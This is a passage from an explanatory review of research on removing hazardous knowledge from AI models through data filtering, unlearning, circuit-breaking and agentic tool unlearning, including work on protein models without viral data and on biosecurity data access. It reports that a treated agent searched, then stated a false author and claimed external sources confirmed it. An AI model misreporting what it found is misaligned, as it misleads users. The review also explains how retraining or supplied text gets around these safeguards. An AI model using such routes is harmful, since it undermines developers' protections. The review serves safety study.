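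To test the prediction in *UnUnlearning*, O'Brien and colleagues needed questions that a model could answer either from memory or by reading. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the WMDP forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while non-experts were supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. They also told Claude where to put the correct answer and not to make it the longest, because always picking the longest choice works well on WMDP.

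Each question then appeared in both a closed-book test and an open-book test, which supplied the abstract. Suppose an abstract reports that honeybees in a certain meadow visited blue flowers more often than yellow, white or red ones, and the question is which colour they preferred. A model that knows nothing about the study has a one-in-four chance of answering correctly in the closed-book test. In the open-book test, it only has to find the right sentence in the abstract.

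O'Brien and colleagues published the scores as a bar chart without exact values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and described the pattern in words:

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Well above the filtered model | High |
| Filtered | Close to chance (0.25) | Slightly below the unfiltered model |
| Filtered, with circuit-breaking | Low | Low, despite the supplied answer |

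The prediction held for the filtered model. It had almost none of the relevant knowledge in its weights, yet giving it a single paragraph brought it close to a model trained on everything. The researchers thought the small remaining gap might exist because a model does best when it can combine a passage with knowledge already in its weights.

How much this result shows depends on how difficult the questions were. The instructions to Claude specified PhD-level questions that required solid background knowledge even with the source paper at hand, but the study describes questions that the abstract should make trivial. The results fit the second description better, because a small model with little relevant background could answer the questions. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can still read about a removed topic and pick out a stated fact. It is weaker evidence that the model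 could understand a long technical paper or combine information from several.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave each model a short passage that they knew contained the answer, so the models didn't have to search for it. They compared this to a search engine with perfect results. An agent that searches for itself has a harder task than this open-book test, because it has to choose what to search for and may find pages that are irrelevant, misleading or contradictory. On the other hand, the models tested were small and could not follow instructions or hold a conversation, and current models are far better at reading comprehension.

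### Why circuit-breaking blocked reading

Circuit-breaking is a treatment that developers apply to a finished model to scramble its processing of a chosen topic. Like CUT, the unlearning method published with WMDP, it works on the model's activations. In the notation used earlier for CUT, with $x_f$ for text from the forget set and $x_r$ for text from the retain set, training aims for

$$M_{\text{new}}(x_f)\cdot M_{\text{old}}(x_f) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M_{\text{new}}(x_r) \approx M_{\text{old}}(x_r).$$

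The first condition makes the new activations on hazardous text point at right angles to the old ones, so that they no longer carry the same information. The second keeps the model's processing of other text unchanged. CUT pushes the activations towards those of a novice, whereas circuit-breaking only has to push them away from their original direction.

Circuit-breaking the unfiltered model, with additional training against disturbances to its activations, worked about as well as filtering on closed-book questions. The model's download page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, reports that this version scored 27.4% on the multiple-choice questions and 24.4% when it rated each answer separately, and that its general ability was intact.

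Filtering and circuit-breaking have different effects when the model is given a passage on the forbidden topic. Filtering changes what the model has stored but not the general reading ability it learned from millions of other documents, so the model can use a new paragraph about viruses much as it would use one about honeybees. Circuit-breaking disrupts the model's processing of any text on the topic, wherever that text comes from. If honeybees were the forbidden topic, the model's activations would become scrambled as it read the abstract, and the sentence about blue flowers would be of little use to it.

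The same property means that circuit-breaking also interferes with legitimate work. A vaccine researcher who gave the model a legitimate paper would encounter the same scrambling. Circuit-breaking would also undermine a dual-use database for trusted users, which requires the model to read what it receives.

Circuit-breaking is also fragile. It was the method used on the suppressed models that recovered after training on Wikipedia text. It can therefore protect a closed model, whose users cannot change the weights, better than an open one. Adding it to a filtered model gave the best overall results in the researchers' tests, since each method covered some of the other's weaknesses. However, no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

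### Does it matter if people can search for themselves?

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues gave a reason not to worry too much about the open-book result. The model would provide little uplift, because a person can use a search tool without it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. On this view, removing knowledge from the weights still helps, because it takes away what the model could add to a search.

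The argument is strongest when finding the passage is the only hard part. That was true of the open-book test, at least as the researchers described it, because a non-expert with the abstract could answer the question unaided. The argument is weaker when someone has to read hundreds of papers, notice where they disagree and turn them into a plan, because a model could help a great deal with that even if every paper were freely available. Trials that compare people using AI with people who have only the internet can measure directly how much it helps.

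By autumn 2026, O'Brien had changed his mind about the footnote. He wrote that he had focused too much on the chatbots of summer 2025 and too little on what would come next. He already knew how to program, he said, but a group of AI agents running his experiments around the clock still made him far more productive. He worried that the paper's account of filtering was too optimistic, because it emphasised what filtering could achieve instead of how an attacker could get around it.

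O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, since people can retrain them or supply the missing text. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable. He wants an open-weight model that cannot learn the hazardous material from later training or reason about it when it appears in a prompt. Nobody knows how to build one, and he expects the research to be very hard. One reader of his statement had seen little sign that open-model developers treat filtering as a complete solution, and asked which companies did.

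O'Brien's own experience is some evidence against the footnote's general claim, because it shows that a person who already knows a field can still gain a lot from a model. It is less informative about filtered models. The agents that help him with programming learned a great deal about it during training, so they can search for the right things and recognise a good answer. A model trained without a subject would start with neither advantage. Researchers need to let such a model do its own searching to find out how much that matters.

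## Unlearned models that look up what they forgot

Two studies from 2026 let models search for information themselves. The models had undergone unlearning rather than filtering, and the forgotten subjects were harmless. The results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that search tools brought back much of what their models had forgotten, but in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, a search tool made the models worse at answering questions about both forgotten and remembered subjects.

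### Stephen King and Harry Potter

To measure tool-mediated recovery, Chen and colleagues used two existing question sets. RWKU covers famous people such as Stephen King, and they used the first 100 people on its list. MUSE covers the Harry Potter books, and they first fine-tuned their models on the books so that there was something to unlearn.

After unlearning, each model was tested alone and then as an agent. The agent could search the web, open pages, and query two local databases, one with summaries about famous people and one with passages from the books. The answers were therefore usually available to it.

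The score for famous people measures how much of the correct answer appears, in the right order, in the model's reply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{longest sequence of words shared by reply and correct answer}}{\text{number of words in the correct answer}}.$$

The table gives scores on forgotten subjects, so a lower score means more forgetting. If the correct answer is "Portland, Maine", a reply of any length that includes both words scores 100%, and one with only "Portland" scores 50%. The models have 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the unlearning method is negative preference optimization.

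| Subject and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| People, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| People, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| People, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |

In four of the five rows, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model did from memory. But search helps any model, so it is fairer to give both the same tools. On famous people, unlearning then lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 6 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by less than one. The exception was the smallest model when tested on the books, where the gap was still 13.5 points. Chen and colleagues also tried three other unlearning methods on famous people with the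 smallest model and found the same pattern.

An agent also gets different instructions from a plain chatbot and may write longer answers, which could raise its score without any search. Chen and colleagues tested this by turning off the agent's tools. On famous people, the smallest unlearned model then scored 45.8, compared with 44.6 outside the agent and 68.6 with tools, so nearly all of the rise depended on the tools.

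Even so, the tools did not always supply the answer. In one example, the agent searched for King's birthplace and found nothing, then answered "Portland, Maine" anyway, citing general knowledge. The fact must have survived unlearning in the weights. Chen and colleagues count this as recovery because their definition covers any final answer that reveals the target, whatever its source. The scores therefore probably overstate how much the agents learned from their tools, though Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

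### Training an agent not to look

Since the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its tool calls, Chen and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour before release. Their method, agentic tool unlearning, adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge, another language model, scores the whole trajectory

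$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_K, o_K, y),$$

where $x$ is the question, each $a_k$ is an action such as a search, $o_k$ is what the tool returned, and $y$ is the final answer. On a forgotten subject, the rewards are:

- +1 for a refusal or an uninformative answer
- +0.3 for an ambiguous answer that does not clearly reveal the target
- −0.5 for going after the target without exposing it
- −1 if information about the target appears anywhere in the trajectory
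- −2 if the final answer gives the target away.

On other subjects, the model receives +1 for a correct and helpful answer and −1 for a needless refusal. The training also includes 80 ordinary tool tasks, such as checking a calendar, so that the model does not learn to avoid tools altogether.

The model makes four attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others:

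$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. For example, if the model refuses in one attempt (+1), searches and finds nothing in another (−0.5), and reveals the answer in two more (−2 each), the mean reward is −0.875, so training favours the refusal strongly and the failed search slightly. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

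On famous people, this reduced the smallest model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 45.1 it scored without them. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 86.0 to 33.8. On the books, the smallest model fell from 29.8 to 15.8 and the 8-billion-parameter model from 32.9 to 22.4. The effect also held when the researchers replaced the search tools with similar ones the model had not trained with. Strongly worded instructions to use the tools raised the score in some cases, but never to the untreated model's level.

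The training used questions about the forgotten subjects, so the model might have learned to avoid particular questions rather than the subjects. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 28 questions about Stephen King and tested it on 19 others. Its score fell from 52.6 to 36.8, which is encouraging but rests on very few questions. The choice of judge also mattered a lot. The best results came from a 7-billion-parameter judge whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters. With an 8-billion-parameter judge whose ratings agreed less well, the smallest model's score fell only to 60.0.

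The treatment weakened some abilities the models were meant to keep. On questions close to the forgotten people, the smallest model's score fell from 60.6 to 55.8 and the 7-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points, while the 8-billion-parameter model gained 5. On 40 tasks with unfamiliar tools, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, still above the original model's 80%. Training the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people took fewer resources and did less damage to nearby knowledge, but it only reduced the score to 59.9.

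The examples suggest that the treatment can also lead an agent to state falsehoods. When Chen and colleagues asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the untreated agent looked it up and correctly named H. P. Lovecraft. The treated agent also searched, but it named Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge confirms" this. The rewards for forgotten subjects penalise revealing the truth but include no specific penalty for stating a falsehood. The treated agent still used tools on 63.6% of questions about forgotten people, down from 76.6%, so it often searched and then did not report what it found.

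This is a different goal from making a model ignorant. A model that had never read about Stephen King would presumably look him up when asked. The strict definition of unlearning compares a model with one that never trained on the material, so by that definition a model that avoids the search is not behaving as an ignorant one would. Agentic tool unlearning is closer to training a model to refuse, extended to its use of tools. Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone with the weights could undo it by retraining, which has defeated many other safeguards added after training.

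A developer could also make a model forget how to use a tool. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToolDelete, a method that cut a model's performance with the removed tools from 75.7 to 28.7 and left its performance with its other tools almost unchanged. But a model that cannot search is much less useful, and a user can still paste text into its prompt.

### Three channels and a worst case

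AUBench, the benchmark in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, treats the agent as a whole system that can hold or obtain a fact through its parameters, its memory or its tools. Memory here means notes, summaries and records that the agent keeps outside the model and consults in later conversations.

Memory is a separate problem because a fact can spread from one record to others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a loop they call backflow. A model that has lost a fact reads it in an old note and uses it in an answer, which the agent saves as a new note, so deleting the original note may not remove the fact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* summarises an experiment in which planted secrets could still leak from summaries after the researchers had deleted the original conversations. Only a full purge or redaction stopped the leaks. *Can Agents Forget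 When Asked?* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that they largely failed to forget on request.

AUBench defines how recoverable the forgotten material is by its most successful route:

$$R = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, c, \alpha).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are questions about the forgotten material, $c$ is a condition such as "weights alone" or "with memory", and $\alpha$ is any permitted way of prompting the agent and using its tools. $S$ scores how much of the target the trajectory reveals, and the formula averages this score over the questions for each combination of $c$ and $\alpha$. The supremum (sup) is in effect the highest of these averages. An agent has successfully unlearned if the supremum is below a chosen threshold and the agent's usefulness on other material has not fallen by more than a second threshold.

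A safeguard should be measured by its worst case. An average could make an agent look safe because three routes fail, even though a fourth gives the answer every time. The definition covers only permitted strategies and sources, so a developer cannot use it to rule out a route that nobody included.

The benchmark uses TOFU's 200 fictional authors, so nothing about them should be in a model's original training data. The researchers turned TOFU's question-and-answer pairs into author profiles and built 800 offline web pages with a local search index. The test is repeatable because the pages and search rankings do not change between runs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B after unlearning ten of the authors; the other 190 were meant to be retained.

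They used three unlearning methods: gradient difference, KL minimization and negative preference optimization. The first two make the forgotten answers less likely. Gradient difference also trains on retained answers, while KL minimization keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original's. The table shows scores on the forgotten authors, in per cent. The original models scored 49.8 (Llama) and 43.6 (Qwen) from their weights alone.

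| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, negative preference | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, KL minimization | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, negative preference | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

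Under the worst-case definition, only the highest number in each row counts. Low scores with search don't make a model safer, because anyone who wants the answer can leave out the search tool. KL minimization on Qwen shows why the definition is useful. With the weights alone, it scored 16.8 and looked like the most effective method on that model, but its worst case of 36.9 was the highest of the three methods. These maxima are lower bounds on the true worst case, since the researchers tried only a fixed set-up for each condition.

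### Why search made the agents worse

The search tool made the agents worse at the task in general, not just at recovering forgotten facts. With search, their average score on the 190 retained authors fell from 34.9 to 17.3, about the same drop in points as on the forgotten authors.

Some of this was simple malfunction. With the search tool, Qwen returned an empty answer to 24% to 58% of questions, depending on the method, while Llama almost never did. After gradient difference or KL minimization, Llama called the tool on at least 96% of questions but still wrote poor answers.

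In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Llama scored 50.4 on retained authors from its weights alone after unlearning with KL minimization, compared with 50.2 for the original model. Giving the unlearned model a search tool halved its score to 24.8. The paper suggests that unlearning had left the models with altered knowledge that clashed with the search results, but Llama had little altered knowledge for them to contradict. The way the agent searched, or the way it presented what it found, seems a more likely cause.

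The memory condition supports this. The memory system puts relevant notes into the prompt automatically, so the model only has to read them. With memory, the average score on retained authors rose from 34.9 to 56.8, and all six unlearned models improved. They could use information about an author when it was already in the prompt, but did badly when they had to request it.

AUBench tested the unlearned models with a search tool, but the original models answered only from their weights. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop was due to unlearning and how much would have occurred in any model of that size. Chen and colleagues also gave the original model the search tool, so they could tell what unlearning had changed.

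*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) offers evidence that small models can have this trouble without any unlearning. Giving an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B passages from a search lowered its accuracy from 24.0% to about 17%. Of the questions a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could not answer alone, it got only 14.6% right even when a passage contained the words of the correct answer. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because Pandey ran the Qwen model in a compressed form and required an exact match with the expected answer, and because a passage can contain the right words without answering the question.

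Scoring may also explain part of the contrast between the two agent studies. AUBench counts the words that the reply and the correct answer share, then divides by the length of both:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in reply} + \text{words in correct answer}}.$$

If the correct answer is "Portland, Maine" and the agent replies "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine", the reply scores 100% on Chen and colleagues' measure but only 44% on $F_1$, because five of its seven words are extra. An agent that pads its answer with details from a web page would therefore lose points in AUBench but not in Chen and colleagues' test.

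Unlearning can still damage a model's ability to use information about a forgotten subject when the prompt supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models about TOFU authors and put the correct answer in the prompt. In one example, they asked a small model how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his writing and included a sentence with the answer. After five of the six unlearning methods, the model failed to answer correctly, and after several it produced gibberish.

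The damage depended on the method. With the answer supplied in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 out of 1 after negative preference optimization but only 0.05 after RMU, which scrambles the model's internal processing. Peng and colleagues repaired this by adding a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original's whenever the prompt contains the fact. The RMU model then scored 0.97 and still could not answer from memory. The repair helps people who want the model to use their own documents. It also shows that failing to use a source is a side effect of particular methods, so developers should not count on unlearning to block the open-book route.

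### Whether the forgotten authors were there to find

It is unclear whether AUBench's search tool could have returned the forgotten facts. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* states in a figure that the memory and the profile store "contain no record of the forget entity" (the forgotten author). But when it describes how the benchmark was built, it lists 200 author records and 4,000 facts, which covers every author in TOFU, and it says in its discussion of results that memory restored access to the forgotten knowledge.

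The scores fit the figure better, because memory raised the average on retained authors by 22 points but on forgotten authors by only about 4, as one would expect if the forgotten authors were missing from the memory. The published example gives mixed evidence. The question is about Raven Marais, a forgotten author whose mother was a zoologist. With memory, the model mentioned the zoologist mother, which it had not done from its weights alone. With search, it described the childhood of a different author, Simon Makoni, as it might if the search had found no profile of Marais and returned Makoni's instead.

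If the store held no record of the forgotten authors, the agents had nothing to recover, so their low scores with search don't measure recovery. If it did hold a record, the agents failed to use it, but they failed with the retained authors too. In either case, the benchmark does not show that unlearning still works when a model has access to a source. It does show that a low score can come from a broken agent, and that forgetting in the weights is a poor guide to what the complete system will reveal.

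The two studies are compatible because recovery depends on both access to the source and how well the agent uses it. Chen and colleagues' agents had the source and used it well enough to undo most of the unlearning. AUBench's agents used their search tool badly and may not have had access to the source.

### From single facts to technical knowledge

Larger models are much better at searching, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They collected about 100,000 documents and 830 hard questions, each of which requires several pieces of evidence. Because the collection is fixed, they could compare how a model performs when it has to search and when it is given the right documents. None of the models had undergone unlearning. Finding the evidence was a far bigger obstacle than understanding it for both Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B answered 83% of the questions when it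 was given the evidence and 10% when it had to search, while GPT-4.1 answered 93% and 35%.

That obstacle is shrinking. GPT-5 reached 70% with search, running more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B averaged less than one. In 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69% with a standard search tool and 80% with a better way of reading the same collection. Chen and colleagues and AUBench used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their results probably understate what a strong agent could recover from a source it can reach.

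However, technical knowledge may be harder to recover than a novelist's birthplace. A question such as "Where was Stephen King born?" contains almost everything needed to search for the answer, and the answer is a few words long. Someone who wants to carry out a technical task may need many pieces of information, including some they do not know to ask for, and must decide which sources to believe when they disagree. The scores in both studies measure matching words, so they don't show whether an agent could do this.

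Qian and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten facts without giving their models any new information. For five of the six unlearning methods, questions that required several steps generally recovered more than direct ones, so adding steps does not always make removed knowledge safer. The models could draw on related facts that unlearning had left intact. An agent could also use such facts to fill gaps in its search results.

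The unlearned models in these experiments probably differ most from a model trained without a whole field in how much background they retained. They had lost information about certain people or books, but they retained general knowledge, such as what a novelist is and what a biography usually contains. A model trained without a whole field would lack that kind of background. It might pick up the basic terms from the first few pages it reads, in which case the gap would only slow it down.

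Agentic tool unlearning would also be harder to apply to a technical field. When the subject to be forgotten is Stephen King, the judge can compare each answer with a known fact. In dual-use science, the same search might serve a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and several harmless-looking searches might together supply what the developer wanted to remove. If the judge penalised all of these searches, the model would learn to avoid ordinary biology, but if it penalised only obvious requests, the model could still gather the information through the others.

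## Protein models trained without viral data

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models that specialise in biology. These models learn from biological data instead of ordinary writing, so filtering removes skill at predicting certain molecules, which a sentence in a prompt could not restore. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how much of this skill filtering removes and how hard it is to restore.

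### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 common kinds as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on a huge collection of these strings. In the kind that Maiwald and colleagues studied, training hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest.

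A model can learn something useful this way because, as Brian Hie said in BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, "evolution has left its imprint on biological sequences". Hie co-led the work on Evo 2, a similar model for DNA. Organisms with badly broken proteins tend to die out, so the surviving sequences contain information about what works. If one position in a bee protein holds the same amino acid in nearly every insect, a model will give any other amino acid a low probability there. A researcher can treat that as a prediction that the change would damage the protein. Evo 2 predicted the effects of certain human mutations with more than 90% accuracy, including some in a gene associated with breast cancer.

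The same skill could help a vaccine researcher anticipate how a virus will change, or someone else make a virus worse. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that some developers had left out virology data because they worried about releasing that capability. They had no expert guidance on which data mattered, so they guessed. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of the protein model ESM3 excluded many viral proteins from its open version.

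These developers have few alternatives to filtering their training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that developers usually release biological models with open weights, so they can't rely on output filters, and that the models are small enough to share and modify easily. Some developers have therefore cited data filtering to justify releasing the weights.

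### What the filter removed

Maiwald and colleagues trained models from the widely used ESM-2 family in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size with and without viral proteins, so they could compare filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. They tested whether the models could predict hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effect, and identify which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

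The first test measures a model's average loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid at the $i$-th of $N$ hidden positions. A lower loss is better. With 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Since $e^{0.161} \approx 1.17$, the unfiltered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 17% higher. On other proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any size, which is a difference of less than 1% in probability.

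This effect is fairly modest, but it grew with model size, as did the effect on the mutation test. The score on that test is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest with a filter that removed all viral proteins.

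| Proteins tested | Improvement, unfiltered | Improvement, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As the models grew, the filtered ones improved on viral proteins only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. On other proteins, they improved practically as much. Filtering lowered the viral score by 0.124 at the largest size but had no clear effect on this test at the three smallest sizes.

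The losses also varied widely between virus families. Among families with enough proteins to measure, one accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss of skill at predicting hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss on the mutation test. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, and filtering can only remove skill that a model would otherwise have had. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so filtering might remove more skill from a better one. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably widen it.

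A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broader one, as it did in the text models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. In the 650-million-parameter models, excluding only proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training entries, yet it had nearly two-thirds of the effect of the broadest filter, which removed 4.8%. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes or filters could be due to chance.

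### What it cost to restore

After further training on the removed viral families, the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones at predicting hidden amino acids and ranking mutations, although they still scored slightly lower on some individual mutation tests. This training took at most 20 hours on a single H100, an AI training chip, or about $80 of computing time at $4 an hour. The models got slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was at most about a tenth of what they regained.

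Larger models needed more data to recover, although the researchers had expected them to need less because larger models learn faster. They did learn faster, but they also started further behind. Maiwald and colleagues think the data requirement could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The trend offers little protection for the models people use in biology, which tend to be small.

The largest filtered model regained some of the skill without viral data when the researchers gave it extra training on the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. It made up 63% of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. However, the same training also helped the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. This resembles deduction from related facts, because some knowledge of how mutations affect proteins in general carries over to viruses.

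Earlier research on genome models had similar results. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that training Evo 2 on the viral genomes excluded from its original data improved some of its dual-use capabilities, but Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if that data had not been filtered. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also reported that models could quickly regain excluded knowledge in some cases.

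### Why filtering seemed more durable in text models

The $80 cost does not necessarily mean that this safeguard was much weaker than the filtering of the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. Those models had not fully recovered after 10,000 steps of retraining, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those runs would cost only about $50. Full recovery would presumably have cost more, though nobody has measured how much more.

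The supply of training material explains the difference better. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so the researchers left the cost of finding and preparing it out of their estimate. They warn that leaving it out might not be reasonable for other kinds of models. Suitable documents on a hazardous subject may be much harder to collect, as O'Brien and colleagues hoped.

Model size may also matter. The text models were more than twice as large as the largest protein model, and recovery took more resources for larger models in the protein study. But the two studies used different models, data and tests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

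The form of the tests could also have contributed, although Maiwald and colleagues do not test this. Protein models are trained to predict amino acids, and the main test measures how well they do this. The language models were retrained on scientific papers but tested on exam questions, so they had to convert what they learned into a different form.

The protein results give little support to the idea that filtered models recover easily because they can work out the missing biology themselves. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the model got worse mainly at predicting proteins from those families. It still trained on other viruses, but it needed examples from a family to predict that family's proteins well.

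Maiwald and colleagues tested only retraining as a way to restore the missing knowledge. Some protein models can look up related proteins while making a prediction, much as a language model reads a passage in its prompt. They suspect that filtering would be less effective in these models, because a user could supply the missing viral proteins without changing any weights.

These results don't show how dangerous a restored model would be. The tests measure general performance on viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert a higher score into a probability of harm. The restored models also only matched an ordinary ESM-2 model, which is not especially good with viruses.

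### Restricting the data at its source

Filtering mostly delays the people it is meant to stop if both the removed data and the model's weights are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes this point about genome models and argues that language models can help people undo the filtering. Filtering also affects only the models of developers who choose to do it. For instance, Tu (2026) found in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that some general-purpose models have also learned to predict proteins.

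One response is to control the data before developers get hold of it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much it would help an AI model gain dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
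| BDL-1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced properties | Screening in advance |

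At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they run their code on the data without downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. Training a large AI model in one would need far more computing power than these studies do, and the trained model might have to stay inside because its weights would carry what it had learned from the data.

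Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data is a good thing to restrict because it is expensive and takes expertise to produce, whereas computing power and coding help are easy to get. They add that restricting data would make it safer to release models openly, because fewer people could undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found their results encouraging for this approach. If a model needs data from a particular viral family to do well on that family, withholding the data should have some effect.

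The plan's biggest gap is that it covers only newly created data. It would not have stopped anyone from repeating the protein experiment, which used only public data. The higher levels also depend on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, beyond their sequences, to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce. The protein study gives another reason to doubt the assumption, because training on sequences was enough to restore the models' ability to rank mutations. Under the proposed scheme, plain sequences would mostly be classed as BDL-1, the least strict of the restricted levels.

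Scientists also have reason to worry about how the rules would work. In the United States, committees at the National Institutes of Health already decide who can use certain human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that requests can take months, that appeals are difficult or impossible, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent Pathogen Data Board to set clear rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Other countries would need similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available worldwide.

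The proposal would be hardest to apply during an outbreak. It would lift restrictions on data about a virus causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak qualifies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on January 10, 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were using the early research to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the disease was, and even a short delay could have slowed vaccines and tests. An exception that applied automatically until a panel decided otherwise would avoid the delay, but it would leave the data open when it might be most dangerous.

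The general idea has broader support than these particular rules. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) instead describes them as endorsing a general appeal to prevent misuse of AI, which followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, also favours tiered access to data, but considers it an open question whether controls could focus on human pathogens or would have to cover much more of biology.

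Developers could instead restrict access to their models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to each tool's level of risk, and that funders help pay for the computers that would host restricted models. A developer could then train a model on viral data and still offer it to vaccine researchers. However, the weights of the riskiest tools could not be openly released, and the restrictions would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

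## AI agents doing chemistry and biology with search and code

A language model can use a specialised biology model as one of its tools, along with web search, databases and code. Researchers have been building agents like this for ordinary science since 2023. They did not try to remove chemistry or biology knowledge from the underlying models, so their results do not show whether removed knowledge comes back. The results do show how well an agent can assemble technical knowledge it lacks, and a filtered model with the same tools would probably do no better.

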